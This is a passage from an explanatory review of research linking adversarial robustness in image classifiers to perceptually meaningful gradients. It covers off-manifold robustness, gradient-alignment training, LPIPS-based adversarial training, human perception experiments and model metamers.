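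The TRADES network with λ = 6 is harder to explain, because it was the most robust but produced less recognisable images than adversarial training did. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that the two terms of its loss may need more careful balancing. In this small comparison of single training runs, then, more robustness didn't always mean more meaningful perturbations.

The paper first describes normal training as pure orientation without smoothness, but later says that a normally trained network has neither. The second description seems to refer to a special "adversarial" orientation. The paper gives no independent way to measure this orientation, so it is hard to tell whether it explains the recognisable images or is just another name for them.

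### Robustness away from photographs

Srinivas and colleagues try to identify which directions a classifier should ignore. They assume that photographs lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A small change along the surface produces another plausible photograph, while a change at right angles to it looks like noise.

They call a classifier off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface have little effect on its output. The measure is

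ρ = (average squared response to off-surface noise) / (average squared response to all noise)

For very small noise, the response depends only on the gradient. The ratio ρ then equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component perpendicular to the surface. If the gradient is (3, 1) and the surface runs along the first axis, ρ is 1²/(3² + 1²) = 0.1.

A low value is unlikely to arise by chance. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have about 20 dimensions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a randomly oriented gradient would have about 99.3% of its squared length off a 20-dimensional surface.

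Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, such as an unrelated background. They prove that the gradients of the Bayes classifier lie in the signal part of the surface, because changing the distractor doesn't affect which class is more likely. They propose that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie in this part.

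This suggests why a robustness penalty could have an uneven effect even though it treats all directions alike. The penalty reduces sensitivity in every direction, but the ordinary loss increases it in directions that help classify the training photographs, so the sensitivity that remains should be mostly to the signal. The frequency experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fit this explanation, because adversarial training increased margins most at high frequencies, where photographs vary little.

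The group reported off-manifold robustness in networks trained with adversarial training, randomised smoothing or gradient penalties. They measured perceptual alignment by comparing each classifier's gradients with those of a generative model, and this similarity correlated well with off-manifold robustness. They also distinguished weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive levels of robustness, which affect accuracy and alignment differently. Excessive robustness could explain why the heavily penalised TRADES network lost its meaningful gradients.

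Much of the explanation still rests on assumptions. For tiny noise, robustness off the manifold and gradients along it are nearly the same by definition, so their equivalence doesn't explain why training produces either. The link between the signal and human perception is a hypothesis, and the measure of alignment uses a generative model in place of people.

The division into signal and distractor also doesn't work for every dataset. Srinivas and colleagues note that when a dataset has many diverse classes, even the background can carry information about the label, so no distractor remains. This seems to be true of ImageNet, and many of the most striking pictures come from it. The same problem occurs in CIFAR-10, where a rider helps predict the label "horse" without being part of the horse.

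### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks to have meaningful gradients and then measured their robustness. The loss for a training image x with label y is

cross-entropy(x, y) + λ · Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))]

Here f_c is the network's output for class c, g_c(x) is a target gradient, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of f_c and g_c(x). The second term is zero when every gradient points in the same direction as its target, whatever its length. Training uses only the original photographs, not perturbed images.

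The difficulty is to find target gradients without using a robust network. The simplest choice points from the image towards a representative r_c of the class:

g_c(x) = r_c − x

The group tried several kinds of target: one arbitrary photograph per class, the average of all the class's photographs, the nearest photograph from a limited sample, and targets derived from a diffusion model.

Networks trained this way were much more robust than normal ones and, according to the paper, comparable to adversarially trained ones. They did better than adversarially trained networks when there were few training images or when the network was a vision transformer trained from scratch. Adding the gradient term to adversarial training and TRADES also improved robustness, by up to 2.24% against attacks like those in training and up to 5.25% against others.

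This is the best evidence that the link runs in both directions, but it doesn't show that perceptual meaning causes the robustness. The target gradient r_c − x is the gradient of the function −½‖x − r_c‖². If a network matched these targets in both direction and length, its score for each class would be this function plus a constant, and its decision boundaries would be flat if each class had a single representative. Training for such gradients also encourages a simple, smooth geometry, which could produce the robustness whether or not the gradients mean anything to people.

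A control experiment could represent each class with a fixed pattern of random noise, which would make the targets just as smooth but meaningless. If the resulting networks were equally robust, smoothness would be the better explanation. This objection applies less directly to the targets from the diffusion model, which don't have such a simple form.

### Replacing the pixel norm

The methods described so far limit perturbations by pixel distance, which only loosely tracks how visible a change is. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance. Perceptual adversarial training keeps the usual min-max objective, but the inner step searches for the image with the highest loss within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

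The LPIPS limit can allow a large pixel change that has a small LPIPS distance and rule out a smaller one that alters the picture's appearance, so the set of permitted images isn't shaped like a box or a ball. According to the paper, the limit closely approximates the set of changes that people can't see, and the resulting defences also work against types of attack not used in training.

If LPIPS measured visibility perfectly, an attack would have to make a visible change to fool a classifier that is robust to all changes within an LPIPS limit. The change could exceed that limit without making the image resemble another class.

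LPIPS isn't a perfect guide either, because it worked for Addepalli and colleagues only with features from an adversarially trained network. The choice of perceptual distance can therefore depend on the robustness that researchers want to produce.

### What people report

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) tested human perception directly. It reports that small image perturbations designed with "robustified" artificial neural networks (ANNs) can strongly and precisely change the object category that people see. Perturbations from normal networks did not have this effect.

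This is much better evidence that these images are meaningful to people than pictures chosen and judged by their makers. It also challenges the assumption that small changes to an image never change the category people see. The paper calls the nearby images that lead to a different category "wormholes". Human decision regions, like those of classifiers, have boundaries close to ordinary images in some directions, and robust networks can help find them.

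The measured effect is a lower bound on human sensitivity to small image changes, because the networks are imperfect models of human vision. They may miss some changes that would alter what people see, and the changes they find do not always do so. The paper leaves open whether every image can be changed slightly so that people see a different category, and whether people can be made to see any chosen category this way.

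When a perturbation leads both people and the network to give an image the same new label, it hasn't really fooled the network, but a robust accuracy test still counts the new label as an error.

How often people see the same wrong class as a robust classifier depends on the perturbation budget and the attack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a rough estimate from Bartoldson and colleagues' ratings is that their network and most raters chose the same wrong class for about 284 attacked images, or 11% of those the network mislabelled. If the roughly 632 test images that the network mislabelled without an attack were excluded, the share would be at most 14%.

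So most of the images that network misclassifies at the standard budget don't look like the class it predicts. This is compatible with the striking pictures from earlier work, because PGD in that work kept raising the loss up to a much larger budget, while AutoAttack only has to change the predicted label.

### Images that a network treats as the same

*MAME*, a study that searches for metamers with human feedback, defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Metamers therefore show which changes a network ignores, whereas adversarial examples show which changes it responds to. The images that Engstrom and colleagues made by matching internal features are approximate metamers of their networks.

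If a network had the same invariances as people, its metamers would look alike to people, or at least appear to show the same object. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to compare networks with people and found that their invariances diverge (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*). *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports that an l2-robust network's invariances were closer to people's than a normal network's were, but not the same.

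A classifier's adversarial examples can look meaningful to people even if it ignores large changes in what an image shows. Suppose its output depends only on an animal's stripes. Any perturbation that changes its label must add or remove stripes, so its adversarial examples look meaningful. But the classifier would also keep the label "zebra" if a striped sofa replaced the animal. Similarly, a robust network can have meaningful adversarial examples and still keep its original label for altered MNIST digits that people relabel.
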